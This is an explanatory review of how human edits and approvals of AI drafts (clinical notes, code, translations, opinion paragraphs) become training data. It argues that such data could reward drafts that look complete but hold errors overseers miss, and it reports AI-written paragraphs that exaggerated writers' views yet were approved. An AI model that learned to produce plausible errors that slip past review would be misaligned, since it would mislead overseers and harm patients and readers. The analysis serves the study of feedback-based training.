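# How an edit-and-approve workflow changes what human raters reward

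## What is an edit-and-approve workflow, and how does it become training data?

In an edit-and-approve workflow, an AI system writes a draft, and a person corrects it and approves it for use. Doctors' visit notes are a common example. A program called an ambient scribe listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note. The doctor reads the draft, corrects errors, adds what is missing and signs it into the patient's health record. KFF Health News described one such visit at a practice in Media, Pennsylvania. After thirty minutes, the doctor could show the patient a summary with sections for her medical history, examination findings and a treatment plan for her arthritis and hot flashes.

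Small corrections can matter. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts with the clinicians' final versions in 200 notes from the University of California, Irvine. One edit changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and BID means twice a day). Clinicians also added "lives with spouse" and softened "due to" to "likely due to". Of the edited passages, 40.0% involved orders for tests and procedures, 27.3% involved medication, and 4.1% involved changes in how certain a statement sounded. The sample contained only edited notes, so these figures don't show how often clinicians sign a draft unchanged.

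A wrong statement is a false or unsupported claim in the draft, such as the dose in the Keppra line. A gap is information the draft should include but doesn't, such as the patient's home circumstances. The overseer is the person who corrects these faults, approves the text and is responsible for the result.

Ambient scribes have spread quickly. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that by June 2025, 62.6% of the US hospitals that run Epic, the country's largest health-record system, belonged to a health system that had adopted one or was installing one. Fewer individual doctors report such use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 19% used it to draft replies to patients' messages, up from 9% in 2024.

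Translators have worked this way for longer. They call correcting machine output into a usable text "post-editing", and *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) describes it as common practice before publication. In the translation benchmark *Cultivar* (2026), annotators found an AI paraphrase already in the edit box. They kept it, changed it or went back to the original, then ticked a box to confirm. In software, AI now generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Human developers then review that code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. A customer-support agent may likewise correct a suggested reply before sending it, and a tutor may correct a suggested explanation before a pupil sees it.

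### The overseer and the comparison rater

People who give feedback on AI outputs usually have much less to do. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five annotators per sample compared two responses and marked which was better and by how much. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) rated which answer they would prefer to receive on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". These people are raters, meaning that their judgements go into a data set for training or evaluating models. They do not have to correct either answer or send it to anyone. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) observes that such annotations matter mainly because developers later train on them.

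Overseers edit a text because they need it themselves, whereas comparison raters usually work for pay. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) base their case for learning from edits on this difference in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. They conclude that edits should be of reasonable quality because the user has a stake in solving the problem. That is plausible, but the user also wants to be finished, and these two interests can conflict when a fault is tedious to find.

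A second difference, according to Berger and colleagues, is that a comparison rater judges two finished texts, while a post-editor improves one. The edited version is therefore preferred to the original "by construction". But without a second draft for comparison, the post-editor has to notice weaknesses unaided.

Comparisons between answers are also noisy. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, found only moderate agreement between annotators who ranked pairs of long answers (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They attribute this to one answer seldom being better in every respect. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their judgements three days later, they made the same choice in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Since all human feedback is noisy, the fair question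 about overseers' judgements is whether their errors lean in a particular direction.

### What the overseer leaves behind

An overseer becomes a rater once someone logs the work. The log can hold five signals.

| Signal | Record | Possible use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Approval without changes | The draft went out as written | A text to imitate, or an editing cost of zero |
| Edit distance | A count of the changes between draft and approved text | A cost to reduce |
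| Editing time | The time from opening the draft to approving it | Another measure of cost |
| Draft and edited text | Both versions, side by side | The edited text as a model answer, or as the better of two |
| Explicit rating | A score or ranking from someone who also edits | Preference data |

Misra and colleagues call an approval without changes an "empty edit". It is the most ambiguous entry in the table, because the record is the same whether the draft was flawless or the rater never read it.

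Edit distance has a different weakness, which is that it ignores how much each edit matters. A common version, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Counted in words, correcting the Keppra dose takes two substitutions. Guo and colleagues also list an edit that adds a courtesy, "It was a pleasure to see Ms." followed by the patient's name, which takes eight insertions. The missing courtesy therefore counts four times as much as the wrong dose.

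Editing time includes time spent checking, which edit distance doesn't measure. A doctor may spend five minutes checking a note against the chart and change nothing. But editing time also includes breaks, so CH-Wang and colleagues, who timed their annotators, threw out extreme values.

These signals reflect the faults that the overseer noticed and thought worth fixing, so they don't measure accuracy directly. A surviving error, meaning a wrong statement still in the text after approval, adds nothing to the edit distance or to the time spent on fixes.

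### How preferences train a model

Preference data are records that one output was judged better than another for the same task. The standard way to learn from them begins with a reward model, a separate model that gives each output a numerical score, its reward. The Bradley-Terry formula links the scores to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives a high probability to the choices people made. Developers then use its scores to train the language model, typically by reinforcement learning. The language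 model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

The formula does not include the rater's reason for a choice. Accuracy raises the reward if raters prefer A because it is accurate, and features that save typing raise it in the same way if raters prefer A because it will save them ten minutes of typing.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of texts, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one. It measures this change against a frozen copy of the model from before DPO training, which keeps the model from drifting arbitrarily far. With edit data, the edited text is the preferred one and the draft is the rejected one. A draft that the overseer approved unchanged contributes nothing to DPO training, because the two texts are the same.

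Supervised fine-tuning is simpler. It trains the model to reproduce the approved texts by making each word more probable given the words before it. A draft approved without changes does count here, so the model learns to reproduce it, including any errors the rater left in.

Training can also minimize edit distance directly. Misra and colleagues fit a model that predicts how much editing a draft will need, then train the language model to keep that prediction low. They define the best model as the one whose drafts need the least editing, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, so correctness matters only insofar as it affects what users change.

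### Laboratories that ask raters to edit

Developers have also built editing into the paid rater's job. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators compared responses from two different models and marked how strongly they preferred one on a four-level scale, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a subsequent editing step "to encourage annotators to further improve the preferred response". Annotators either rewrote the chosen response themselves or told the model how to refine it. For some prompts, the data therefore held three responses, with the edited one ranked above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one. Meta took for granted in this fixed order that the edit was an improvement. It trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to select the best of, typically, 10 to 30 new responses to each prompt for supervised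 fine-tuning. An annotator's edit could thus influence which answers the next version of Llama learned to imitate.

A year later, Cohere described a similar step in *Command A* (2025). Annotators rated two responses to each prompt. If one response was rated higher than the other but below the top rating, the annotator had to improve it. Cohere used the rewrites for supervised fine-tuning and included them in the preference pairs that trained both the language model and the reward model.

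Cohere's rule gives raters an incentive to give the better response top marks or call the two equal, because either choice spares them from rewriting. This doesn't show that any of Cohere's raters did so. Cohere and Meta both had the same person judge the responses and do any editing, so after a few tasks, an annotator under either scheme knows that editing may follow the choice.

NVIDIA divided the work differently in *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). One group of annotators wrote feedback on responses and a separate group edited the responses to follow it, so nobody judged a text they would later have to repair. Effort still seems to have affected the edits. Some editors ignored the feedback and followed their own ideas, and their versions were on average 122.1 characters shorter than the originals. Editors who followed the feedback on the same tasks added 32.5 characters.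 Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group shortened responses because deleting is easier than writing. This finding concerns how people edit and provides little evidence about how expecting to edit a response affects its rating.

There is less evidence of training on edits for products in everyday use. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 patient encounters from one product that drafts clinical notes, and they report in *Actionable Feedback* that developers routinely collect the edits clinicians make to such drafts. Several of the researchers work at Abridge, which sells an ambient scribe, so they are well placed to know. But their training experiments used partly synthetic edits, because real ones are not public, and Misra and colleagues tested their methods on simulated users. The data and methods for learning from them therefore exist, but neither paper shows a working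 product that changed because of what its overseers approved.

### From editing to plausible errors

The worry about edit-and-approve workflows is that they could teach models to write text that is complete, plausible and wrong. For that to happen, four things have to be true:

1. People who expect to edit a draft judge it differently from people who do not, and come to favour drafts that look complete and need little work, even when these are less accurate.
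2. Wrong statements in those drafts survive the editing and remain in the approved text.
3. Developers use the resulting approvals, edits and ratings to train models.
4. The trained models write more of the kind of text that gets approved, errors included.

Any step in this chain can fail. If overseers catch nearly every wrong statement, a preference for complete drafts does little harm. If developers filter the log before training, the errors overseers miss may never reach the model. The Llama 3 and Command A papers establish that edits were used for training, but only for edits by paid annotators and only for those two model families.

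The hardest part to establish is whether expecting to edit a draft changes how raters judge it at all. A direct test would randomly assign raters to two groups, give both the same drafts, and tell only one group that they will have to edit and sign the text. No such experiment appears to have been published, so the evidence has to come from studies of related questions, such as how much time and effort editing takes and what people approve.

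## Why might a person who expects to edit judge a draft differently?

Unlike a comparison rater, an overseer has to spend time fixing each fault in a draft. A wrong statement, once noticed, may take a few keystrokes to change, but a gap usually takes longer because the overseer has to recall or look up the missing information and then write it. Overseers therefore have a reason, unrelated to accuracy, to prefer a complete draft.

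### A small cost model

The formula below is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. It gives the perceived editing cost K, the seconds an overseer spends reading a draft and repairing the faults they notice:

K = R + n_e·d·f + n_o·g·w

The overseer takes time R to read a draft with n_e wrong statements and n_o gaps. They notice a share d of the wrong statements and take f seconds to fix each one. They also notice a share g of the gaps and take w seconds to fill each one. After editing, n_e(1 − d) wrong statements and n_o(1 − g) gaps remain on average.

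Suppose it takes 60 seconds to read a draft, 10 seconds to fix each wrong statement and 40 seconds to fill each gap. Draft A has no gaps but three wrong statements, such as "left" instead of "right" in three places in a visit note. Draft B has three gaps and no wrong statements.

| What the overseer notices | Cost of A | Wrong statements left in A | Cost of B | Gaps left in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
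| Everything (d = 1, g = 1) | 90 s | 0 | 180 s | 0 |
| Half the wrong statements, all gaps (d = 0.5, g = 1) | 75 s | 1.5 | 180 s | 0 |
| Half the wrong statements, few gaps (d = 0.5, g = 0.1) | 75 s | 1.5 | 72 s | 2.7 |

An overseer who notices everything is right to prefer A, because both drafts end up free of faults and A takes half as long to finish. But if the overseer misses half the wrong statements, A, the inaccurate draft, leaves 1.5 errors in the approved text. It also seems even quicker to finish, taking 75 seconds instead of 90, because the overseer spends no time fixing unnoticed errors.

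The last row shows the reverse. If overseers rarely notice gaps, B costs 72 seconds and wins, with most of its gaps still there. When two drafts have equally many faults and take equally long to read, the complete one is cheaper only if

d·f < g·w

Here a gap takes four times as long to repair as a wrong statement, so A wins as long as g is more than a quarter of d. If d is 0.5, A wins when g is above 0.125. If both took equally long to repair, A would win only if gaps were easier to notice than wrong statements.

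Whether overseers notice gaps depends on what they already know. Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues (2021), in *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing*, point out that a doctor who edits a visit note also conducted the visit, whereas someone who edits the summary of an unfamiliar document would have to read the whole document first. The doctor should therefore favour complete drafts more strongly. A ready-made draft may itself lower g, because filling a gap that no suggestion points to takes initiative, and the subtitle of *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) gives its finding as "Domain Experts Mediate Model Errors but Take Less Initiative".

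Reading time reduces the advantage of a complete draft, which is usually longer. With d at 0.5 and g at 0.2, B takes 84 seconds and A is only 9 seconds faster. If A has three extra statements that each take three seconds to read, it loses that lead.

An overseer can also throw the draft away, which limits how large K can get. One of the three doctors in the study by Moramarco and colleagues found a draft so frustrating that they pasted in the note they had written themselves. Writing that part of the note from scratch took the doctors between 2 minutes 14 seconds and 4 minutes 21 seconds, so a draft like B, which takes three minutes to repair, might not be worth keeping. The formula also measures only time, and one doctor worried that editing a draft, though quicker than writing, demands more concentration.

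### Three explanations for the same choice

An overseer might approve a draft with errors in it for at least three reasons. The overseer may know that some errors may remain and reasonably decide that avoiding them isn't worth the time. They may also expect the errors to be removed later, either in their own editing or when someone else reads the text. Finally, they may be anchored by the draft, which means they stay too close to it because it was their starting point.

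The example shows how to measure the first two in seconds. With d at 0.5 and g at 1, choosing A over B saves 105 seconds and leaves 1.5 errors, or 70 seconds saved per error. An overseer who would spend more than 70 seconds to avoid one surviving error should choose B. If the same overseer believes a later reader will catch 70% of the remaining errors, they should expect only 0.45 errors to get through, and the threshold rises to 233 seconds.

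Anchoring fits the example less well, because an overseer who takes the draft as the starting point may overlook its gaps as well as its errors. If anchoring cuts the detection rate for both from 1 to 0.5, editing takes 75 seconds for A and 120 for B, so A's advantage shrinks from 90 seconds to 45. Anchoring therefore explains missed errors better than it explains a preference for complete drafts. It also doesn't depend on expecting to edit, since a person who only reads a draft can anchor on it too.

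An experimenter could separate the three by changing one condition at a time and measuring how often people choose A and leave its errors in place.

| Change | If people are saving effort | If they expect later correction | If they are anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will edit the draft | Preference disappears | Preference shrinks | No change |
| One click fills a gap | Preference shrinks | No change | No change |
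| Nobody will check the text after approval | Little change | Preference shrinks | No change |
| A large reward for an accurate final text | Preference shrinks | Preference shrinks, but only at a higher reward | Little change, even if people take longer |

An experiment on whether raters prefer more complete drafts would have to use drafts that are equally readable. Otherwise, the experimenter could mistake a preference for polished prose for a preference for completeness. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports that researchers made substantially fewer edits to AI-written abstracts than to human-written ones, mainly because of properties of the text such as readability rather than their beliefs about AI.

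### Saving effort

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of the effort explanation. In the study, 2,784 people saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. Some participants, chosen at random, had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to reject it.

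Participants who had to supply the correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference vanished once Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics and time on the task. The extra work thus made people more reluctant to object without making them less accurate overall. This is what we would expect if they were saving effort, and it is the best evidence that expecting to make a correction changes a person's judgement. But the results can't show whether participants overlooked the wrong figures or noticed them and let them pass. Each suggestion was a single number, so nobody had to choose between an error and an omission.

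In *How Good is 85%?*, Kay, Patel and Kientz asked people how acceptable they would find a home alarm that recognises strangers, given various rates of false alarms and missed intruders. The alarm texted the owner in one version and called the police in the other. From the answers, they estimated how much weight people gave to false alarms, on a scale from 0 (only missed intruders matter) to 1 (only false alarms matter). The weight was 0.42 for the text message and 0.53 for the police call. The recognition system was the same in both versions, so people judged identical performance differently depending on how much trouble a false alarm would cause. By analogy, people who can delete a wrong statement in seconds should mind it less than a gap they would have to fill. This comparison included only 24 people, and the alarms were hypothetical.

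So far the detection rate d has been a fixed number, but overseers can choose how hard to look. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who makes that choice rationally. The worker's net gain from checking with effort s is

(1 − p_a)·[(b + ℓ)·p_w − C_w]·φ(s) − C_v(s)

Here p_a is the chance that the AI's output is right, and b + ℓ is how much more the worker gets from success than from failure. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task at cost C_w and get it right with probability p_w. The chance of finding an error, φ(s), rises with effort s but with diminishing returns, and C_v(s) is the cost of checking.

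Huang and colleagues subtract the repair cost C_w from the value of finding an error, so finding one is worth less when the repair takes more work. With their illustrative values (b + ℓ = 14 and p_w = 0.75), finding an error is worth 10.5 if redoing the task has no cost (C_w = 0), but only 5.5 if C_w = 5. A person who will have to make the repair therefore has a reason to look less carefully than one who only has to report the error. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) similarly assumes that the effort of correction is part of the burden of checking.

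A worker can check too little from the employer's point of view without any bias or mistaken belief, because the two weigh benefits and costs differently. In the same illustration, success instead of failure is worth 26 to the employer, which counts only 30% of the worker's costs. Huang and colleagues also prove that a tiny difference in skill at finding errors can determine whether checking is a worker's best choice. In their model, however, a worker who finds an error redoes the whole task, and most edits are much smaller.

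Accounts of real behaviour partly fit this explanation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises experiments in which people were less likely to accept wrong AI outputs when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error became more noticeable. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described matching their scrutiny to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. But some also recalled lapses that they couldn't have weighed up, because they hadn't noticed them at the time.

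### Expecting a later correction

People who plan to revise a text may accept it more readily. Many of the writers in *Reactive Writers* (2026) treated AI suggestions as template text they could change, which appeared to make them more willing to accept the suggestions. One said, "For me, suggestions are more like a default." In the example, such a writer chooses A assuming that d will be 1, but then edits with d at 0.5. An experimenter could test this by asking people beforehand how many errors they expect to find and comparing that with how many they do find.

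The idea that people relax because somebody else will check after them has less support. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search images for rare targets, in a task modelled on mammogram reading. Some worked alone and others in pairs, one after the other. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, neither put in less effort than people working alone. In an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, inspectors who assumed a colleague would follow them found as many flaws in ultrasound images of a copper component as inspectors working alone. Cymek's own groups had only about 20 people each, enough to reveal a large difference but not a small one.

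Position in the sequence mattered more. Second inspectors who could see the earlier marks spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors but found about as many targets. In a document-checking study that Cymek reviews, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable.

An overseer always works after the AI. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects on circuit boards. For half of them, a robot had already marked the defects. The robot made no mistakes in the first three rounds, then missed five defects in the fourth. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2. Both groups uncovered almost all of each board and took their time. Cymek and colleagues suspect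 that the students paired with the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, trust in earlier work can lower d without shortening R, and a log of editing time wouldn't show the change. But the robot inspected the boards rather than making them, so an overseer may trust an AI that wrote the draft less than these students trusted the robot.

### Anchoring on the draft

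If anchoring were just a way to save effort, a large enough reward should reduce it. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with students in Nairobi. Each student used their phone number and year of birth to generate an arbitrary number near 20 or near 80. They then said whether some quantity, such as the minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below that number, and estimated the quantity.

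When students were offered an ordinary bonus, each extra point in the arbitrary number raised their estimates by about 0.49 points, so those who started near 80 answered about 29 points higher than those who started near 20. Enke and colleagues offered other students a bonus 100 times as large, worth more than a month's income. These students took 24% longer, but the arbitrary number influenced them just as much. This is evidence against treating anchoring and effort saving as the same thing. Unlike an arbitrary number, an AI draft may be mostly right, so staying close to it is often reasonable.

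People who edit a draft may keep more of its content than its wording. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) compared texts that people wrote with and without AI and found that AI made the final texts more alike under both incentive schemes tested. People still revised a lot, and the AI's first drafts were 43% more similar to one another in meaning than the final versions were. In one of the paper's studies, the similarity in wording had almost disappeared by the final version, but the similarity in meaning remained. A wrong statement could survive that kind of revision, even though the large edit distance would suggest careful work. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), which concerns spoken descriptions of videos for blind viewers, warns that editors may touch up flawed text when they ought to rebuild it.

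### Being answerable for the text

Overseers who are responsible for the approved text could value accuracy more and so choose draft B. Research on accountability gives only partial support for this. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, review experiments in which having to answer for a judgement made people take contrary evidence more seriously. In other experiments, it made people defensive or more easily swayed by "superficially plausible but specious reasoning", which is a concern for anyone reviewing fluent drafts.

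Tetlock and Mellers distinguish between holding people accountable for how they worked and for whether they were right. An overseer who is accountable only for results has little reason to worry about an error that nobody will trace back to them. One who is accountable for the process has a reason to check, but also a reason to work at looking thorough. Making people accountable also does not guarantee that they feel responsible. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made airline pilots accountable for their performance in flight scenarios with automated systems, it did not significantly change how well the pilots did.

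## Do people who edit and approve prefer complete drafts to accurate ones?

No published study appears to have asked overseers to choose between a fuller draft and a more accurate one, or to have varied whether people judging whole drafts expect to edit them. Beck and colleagues came closest, but their participants judged single figures.

The available studies address this question only indirectly, by measuring how long people take to repair each kind of fault, which imperfect systems they accept, and which texts they approve as their own. They suggest that people favour drafts whose faults are easy to repair. Whether those drafts are also less accurate depends on the task, and above all on how easily people can see the faults.

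### What takes doctors longest to repair

Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, timed five general practitioners (GPs) as they corrected notes of 57 mock consultations. For each consultation, the GPs listened to a recording, took their own notes, and then corrected five other notes. Language models had written four of these and the doctor who held the consultation had written the fifth, but nobody told the GPs this. The GPs then sorted the faults they had found into incorrect statements and omissions.

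| Average per note | Written by the doctor | Written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Editing time | 96.5 s | 136.4 s |
| Incorrect statements | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Omissions | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Length in sentences | 16.9 | 21.5 |

Editing time rose with the number of omissions and the number of incorrect statements, but the correlation was stronger for omissions (0.769) than for incorrect statements (0.543). A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Moramarco and colleagues suggest that typing a missing statement takes longer than deleting or changing a wrong one.

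Notes with more omissions also tended to have more incorrect statements (a correlation of 0.384), so each fault's correlation with editing time partly reflects the other fault. Adjusting for this widens the difference between the two. Together, the three correlations imply that a note with one standard deviation more omissions took 0.66 standard deviations longer to edit, compared with 0.29 for the same increase in incorrect statements.

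These results fit the cost model's assumption that an omission takes longer to fix than a wrong statement, but they don't prove it. The notes contained more omissions than wrong statements. If the number of omissions also varied more from note to note, it would correlate more strongly with editing time even if both kinds of error took equally long to fix.

The study measured time and did not ask the doctors which notes they would rather have edited. The doctors had just heard the consultation and had their own notes on the screen, which made gaps easy to spot. Even so, they agreed only weakly on how many omissions a note contained (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.374, where 1 is perfect agreement). Moramarco and colleagues attribute this partly to style, since some doctors record everything and others only the most important facts. Doctors who record less have less reason to want a full draft.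 The models were versions of BART, a much older type of language model, so today's drafts may have a different mix of faults.

### What a flawed draft is worth to a programmer

*Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2022) came closer to measuring preference. Professional programmers saw small tasks, each with a correct solution and one written by a model. They first judged whether the two solutions did the same thing, then rated how useful the model's code would be as a starting point, and finally how much effort it would take to correct. The analysis covers 46 people.

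The programmers' usefulness ratings correlated more strongly with how easy the code seemed to correct (0.94) than with how accurate it seemed (0.87). They rated 90 (42%) of the 213 model solutions that failed their tests as at least "somewhat useful". In one example, a function for counting even and odd numbers needed only a little extra code to take the absolute value.

People who expect to edit the code would give ratings like these, and reasonably, since code that needs one small change saves a lot of work. But Dibia and colleagues asked everyone to imagine using the code, so the study has no comparison group that expected not to edit. Each person also gave the three ratings in a row, and people tend to keep such answers consistent, which raises the correlations.

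The programmers could also see the correct solution next to the flawed one, whereas an overseer who misses an error will think the draft both accurate and easy to finish. Because the programmers could easily see errors, the solutions they expected to need less work were mostly the accurate ones. Only 2 of the 77 solutions that passed their tests scored below "somewhat useful". Passing the tests also predicted the effort people expected (0.62) better than textual similarity to the correct solution did (0.48).

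People also want drafts partly to save effort. Participants in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) wrote some texts alone and produced others by editing AI drafts. For future writing in which personal style matters, 58 of the 81 would rather edit a draft, 20 would rather write alone, and 3 would use the AI's text unedited. On average, participants found writing alone somewhat more effortful than editing. Those who preferred writing alone cared more about originality, and less about the effort of editing or the details a draft included.

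### False alarms and misses

Detection systems involve a simpler version of the choice between completeness and accuracy. A false alarm is like a wrong statement in a draft, and a miss is like an omission.

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built two versions of an email assistant that highlights requests for meetings. Clicking a highlight opens a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar. Both versions were right about 10 of 20 emails, but one raised eight false alarms and missed two requests, while the other raised two false alarms and missed eight. Each of 325 people worked through the emails with one version, then answered questions about whether they would use it, recommend it and find it helpful. On a seven-point scale, acceptance averaged 5.65 for the version with more false alarms and 5.12 for the version with more misses, although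 Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted that the version with more misses would score higher.

They suggest that the effort needed to correct each kind of error explains the result. A user can ignore a wrong highlight, but after a missed request the user has to read the email more carefully and enter the date and time by hand. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and did not vary the effort to test it.

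Participants also rated the version with more false alarms 13.4 percentage points more accurate, so they weren't knowingly giving up accuracy for completeness. The question's wording may have contributed to this, because its scale ran from never to always correctly detecting meetings. The version with more false alarms was better by that standard, since it found 5 of 7 requests while the other found 5 of 13.

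Acceptance also depended on what people expected. Among those who used the version with many misses, acceptance averaged 4.56 without any preparation and 5.23 when they had first seen a screen that stated the assistant's accuracy, explained how it worked or let them adjust it.

In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) studied a similar contrast among 78 professional annotators, who drew boxes around faces in 30-second videos so that the faces could be blurred. One group of 26 worked by hand. A second group corrected boxes from a cautious AI, and a third corrected boxes from an over-inclusive AI that kept even doubtful detections. Rejecting a false box throughout a video takes two clicks, but adding a missing one can mean drawing and adjusting it across many frames.

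| | By hand | Cautious AI | Over-inclusive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per video | 1.05 hours | 0.91 hours | 0.73 hours |
| Accuracy before correction (F1) | – | 93.4% | 90.9% |
| Accuracy of the finished work (F1) | 94.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% |

In this task of drawing boxes around faces, the fuller draft was better to edit, although it was less accurate. The group that started with the over-inclusive AI's boxes finished in 20% less time than the group with the cautious AI and found more of the faces. Both groups reached about the same F1, which combines the share of boxes that are right with the share of faces that have a box.

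Some of the saving may have come from other differences between the systems. Xu and colleagues designed the over-inclusive system around annotators' habits, for example by removing very brief detections that were tedious to fix, while the cautious system used a standard face-tracking method.

The annotators worked faster with AI, but that didn't make them prefer it. After a second round of videos without AI, both groups that had used it expressed a stronger preference for working by hand on several points. Xu and colleagues think the annotators may have favoured the method they had used last. No annotator tried both AIs, so the study can't show which one people would choose.

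In both experiments, the extra items were easy to see. A wrong highlight or an empty box shows people where to check, and they can usually dismiss it at a glance. But a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph looks just like a right one. These studies therefore support the idea that people tolerate faults that are easy to remove, but they don't show that people prefer drafts with hidden errors.

### Approving a text that misstates one's opinion

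Writers know their own opinions better than anyone else, so they should be good at correcting an AI that misstates them. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,501 UK adults. Each considered three political propositions, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

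Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's own paragraph. The writers had to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Afterwards, they said which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone.

They left the AI's paragraph unchanged in 77% of cases, and most of their edits in the other 23% were minor. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63.0% of cases, preferred their own in 15.7%, and had no preference in the rest.

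Saving effort can't easily explain this preference, because both paragraphs were already finished when the writers chose. Of those who preferred the AI's version, 52.1% said it reflected their opinion better. Effort may still explain why so few people edited. The experiment shows what overseers approve, but not whether expecting to edit changed their judgement, because it had no group that judged the paragraphs without being asked to edit.

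A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. The researchers included the writers' edits and excluded cases where writers had preferred their own version. On 100-point scales, readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer. They also rated the writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their politics.

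Of these effects, informativeness is the closest to completeness, and the writers welcomed it. When they rated the acceptability of various AI effects from 0 to 100, seeming more informative averaged 72.5 and seeming more extreme averaged 35.0. Many of them therefore approved texts that combined an effect they liked with one they objected to.

The AI distorted readers' ratings most when it had the least information. Across 20 traits, the ratings shifted by an average of 10.5 points when the AI had received only the agreement rating, and 4.8 points when it had rewritten the writer's own paragraph. With only a rating, the AI had to make up all the reasons. Even then, the writers edited fewer than 30% of the paragraphs and preferred more than half of them to their own. They may have agreed with the reasons once they read them, but they had given the AI nothing that supported those reasons.

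#### Warning the writers

The writers may not have known that AI could distort their views, so Röttger and colleagues repeated the procedure with 669 new writers. Most had to acknowledge a notice about AI's effects before editing and again before choosing. One version warned that AI tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their views. Another mentioned only welcome effects, such as clearer writing, and a third mentioned both.

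None of the warnings reliably changed how often writers edited or which paragraph they preferred. Without a warning, writers edited 23.1% of the AI's paragraphs and preferred 57.8% of them to their own. Only 154 to 185 people saw each version, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The warnings also described a general tendency, so a writer could believe them and still think the paragraph on the screen was fine.

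#### Changing the text

In a third study, with 769 writers, Röttger and colleagues tried to make the AI's paragraphs less extreme. Instructing the AI not to distort the writer's stance had no reliable effect. The paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme without the instruction and 6.2 points more extreme with it.

Choosing among several paragraphs worked better. The AI wrote two sets of five candidates, and two models trained on the first study's ratings helped select one. One model predicted how extreme readers would find each candidate. The other used the writer's list of reasons to predict how extreme readers would find the writer's own paragraph. The system chose the candidate whose predicted extremeness was closest to that of the writer's paragraph, penalizing candidates more for being too extreme than for being too moderate.

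This made the AI's paragraphs more faithful, reducing the shift from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers also preferred them less often, in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

The writers may not have liked the exaggeration itself. The selected paragraphs also lost some of the qualities that writers valued: the AI's boost to apparent confidence shrank by 27.3%, to clarity by 26.9% and to apparent knowledge by 16.7%. Readers who found a writer extreme also tended to find them confident and clear, so it was hard to reduce one impression without reducing the others. Whatever the writers' reasons, training on a record of their choices would favour the more exaggerated text.

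#### Effects on readers

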